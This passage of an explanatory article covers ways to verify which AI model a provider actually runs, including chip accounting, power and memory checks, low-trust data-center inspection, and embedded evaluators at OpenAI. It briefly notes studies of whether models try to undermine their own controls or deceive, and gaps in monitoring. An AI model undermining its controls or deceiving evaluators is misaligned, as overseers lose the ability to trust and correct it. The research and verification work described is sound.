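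A proof can show that an approved model produced a reply, but not that the provider's chips did nothing else. Suppose a provider has 1,000 chips, and its proofs account for the work of 800. The other 200 could be idle or running an unapproved model. To rule out the second possibility, the regulator needs to know how many chips there are and what all of them were doing.

Speakers at the AViD workshop discussed several ways to check whether the model in use is the one that was tested. Anjay Friedman of RAND covered securely logging all of a model's inputs and outputs so that inspectors could later recompute a sample. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described using a chip's power consumption to tell what general kind of work it was doing. Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed testing what is in a chip's memory. In one version, the inspector fills all the spare memory with random data, to leave no room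 for a second model, and then asks questions that the chip can answer quickly only if the data is still there.

According to the summary, attestations from inside a data center that the other side controls are unlikely to be enough on their own for agreements between rival countries. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, therefore sets out requirements for a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. It should work with existing hardware, and no confidential data should leave the site, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors have to make sure the equipment is wired correctly. These measures would not detect a data center that the inspectors didn't know about.

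### Evaluators inside the companies

Today, outside evaluators rely mainly on access and contracts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16, 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work with the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff members will study whether models try to undermine their own controls, during training, testing and use within OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

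OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but welcomes the choice of organizations. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which will help readers judge how much its findings cover.

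METR had already evaluated several companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses each company instead of a single release, so a new model doesn't immediately make the assessment obsolete. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

Evaluators working inside a company can learn things that a hash or proof can't show, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model. But the public has to take their findings on trust, and a customer can't use them to check which model answered a question. With little extra work, the evaluators could record hashes of the weights, prompts and filters they examined and publish them with their reports. Customers could then use the hashes to check that they were getting the same model, once the public service attested to the same values.

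### What the law asks for

South and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required providers to disclose technical details about their models. They consider such rules very hard to enforce, because a provider could submit accurate documents about one model and serve another. Schnabl and colleagues suggested in 2025 that future AI laws might endorse or encourage attested tests, which implies that they did not think the law already required them. In November 2026, Anthropic still described proofs as a way to check compliance in the future. Neither source rules out that some country's law or a technical standard requires them.
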